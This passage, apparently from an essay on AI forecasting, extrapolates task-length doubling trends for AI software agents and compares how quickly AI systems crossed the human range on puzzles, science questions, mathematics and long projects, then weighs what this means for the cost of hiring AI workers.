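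The trend in software tasks gives a rough idea of how long AI might stay at the level of a limited human. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 110 minutes. By September 2026 the figure was about 12 hours. That is 2.7 doublings in 17 months, slightly faster than one every seven months. If the figure kept doubling every seven months, AI would have an even chance of completing a month's work (about 167 hours) around the end of 2028. In 2026 AI had an 80 percent chance of completing a 70-minute task, so at the same rate it would have an 80 percent chance of completing a month's work in late 2030.

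Those dates are probably too early for office work in general, because software tasks are easier to define and check than most. They could also be too late if AI speeds up its own development. Taken at face value, they produce these crossing times:

| Work | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No measurable ability, May 2025 | Above the average person, February 2026 | 9 months |
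| Graduate-level science questions | Well below experts, late 2023 | Above experts, about the end of 2024 | About 1 year |
| Mathematics | Good school pupil, March 2023 | New results on old problems, September 2026 | 3½ years |
| Long, loosely defined projects | A minority of simulated office tasks, 2024 | A month's work with 80% reliability, perhaps late 2030 | 2 years so far, perhaps 6 or more |

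The first three rows have clear endpoints, but they cover different parts of the human range, so the order of their times means little. The last row mixes two kinds of task and depends on a trend continuing for four more years. Even so, only a large error would make its time as short as the first row's.

The difference between the rows matters more once cost is considered. In the earlier example, an AGI that starts at sixteen times a worker's wage takes two years to become worth hiring. On tasks like the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, better systems would replace the limited one long before then, so employers would never hire it. On loosely defined projects, the limited system would become cheap enough to hire well before better ones arrived, and employers could run thousands of mediocre AI workers for several years.
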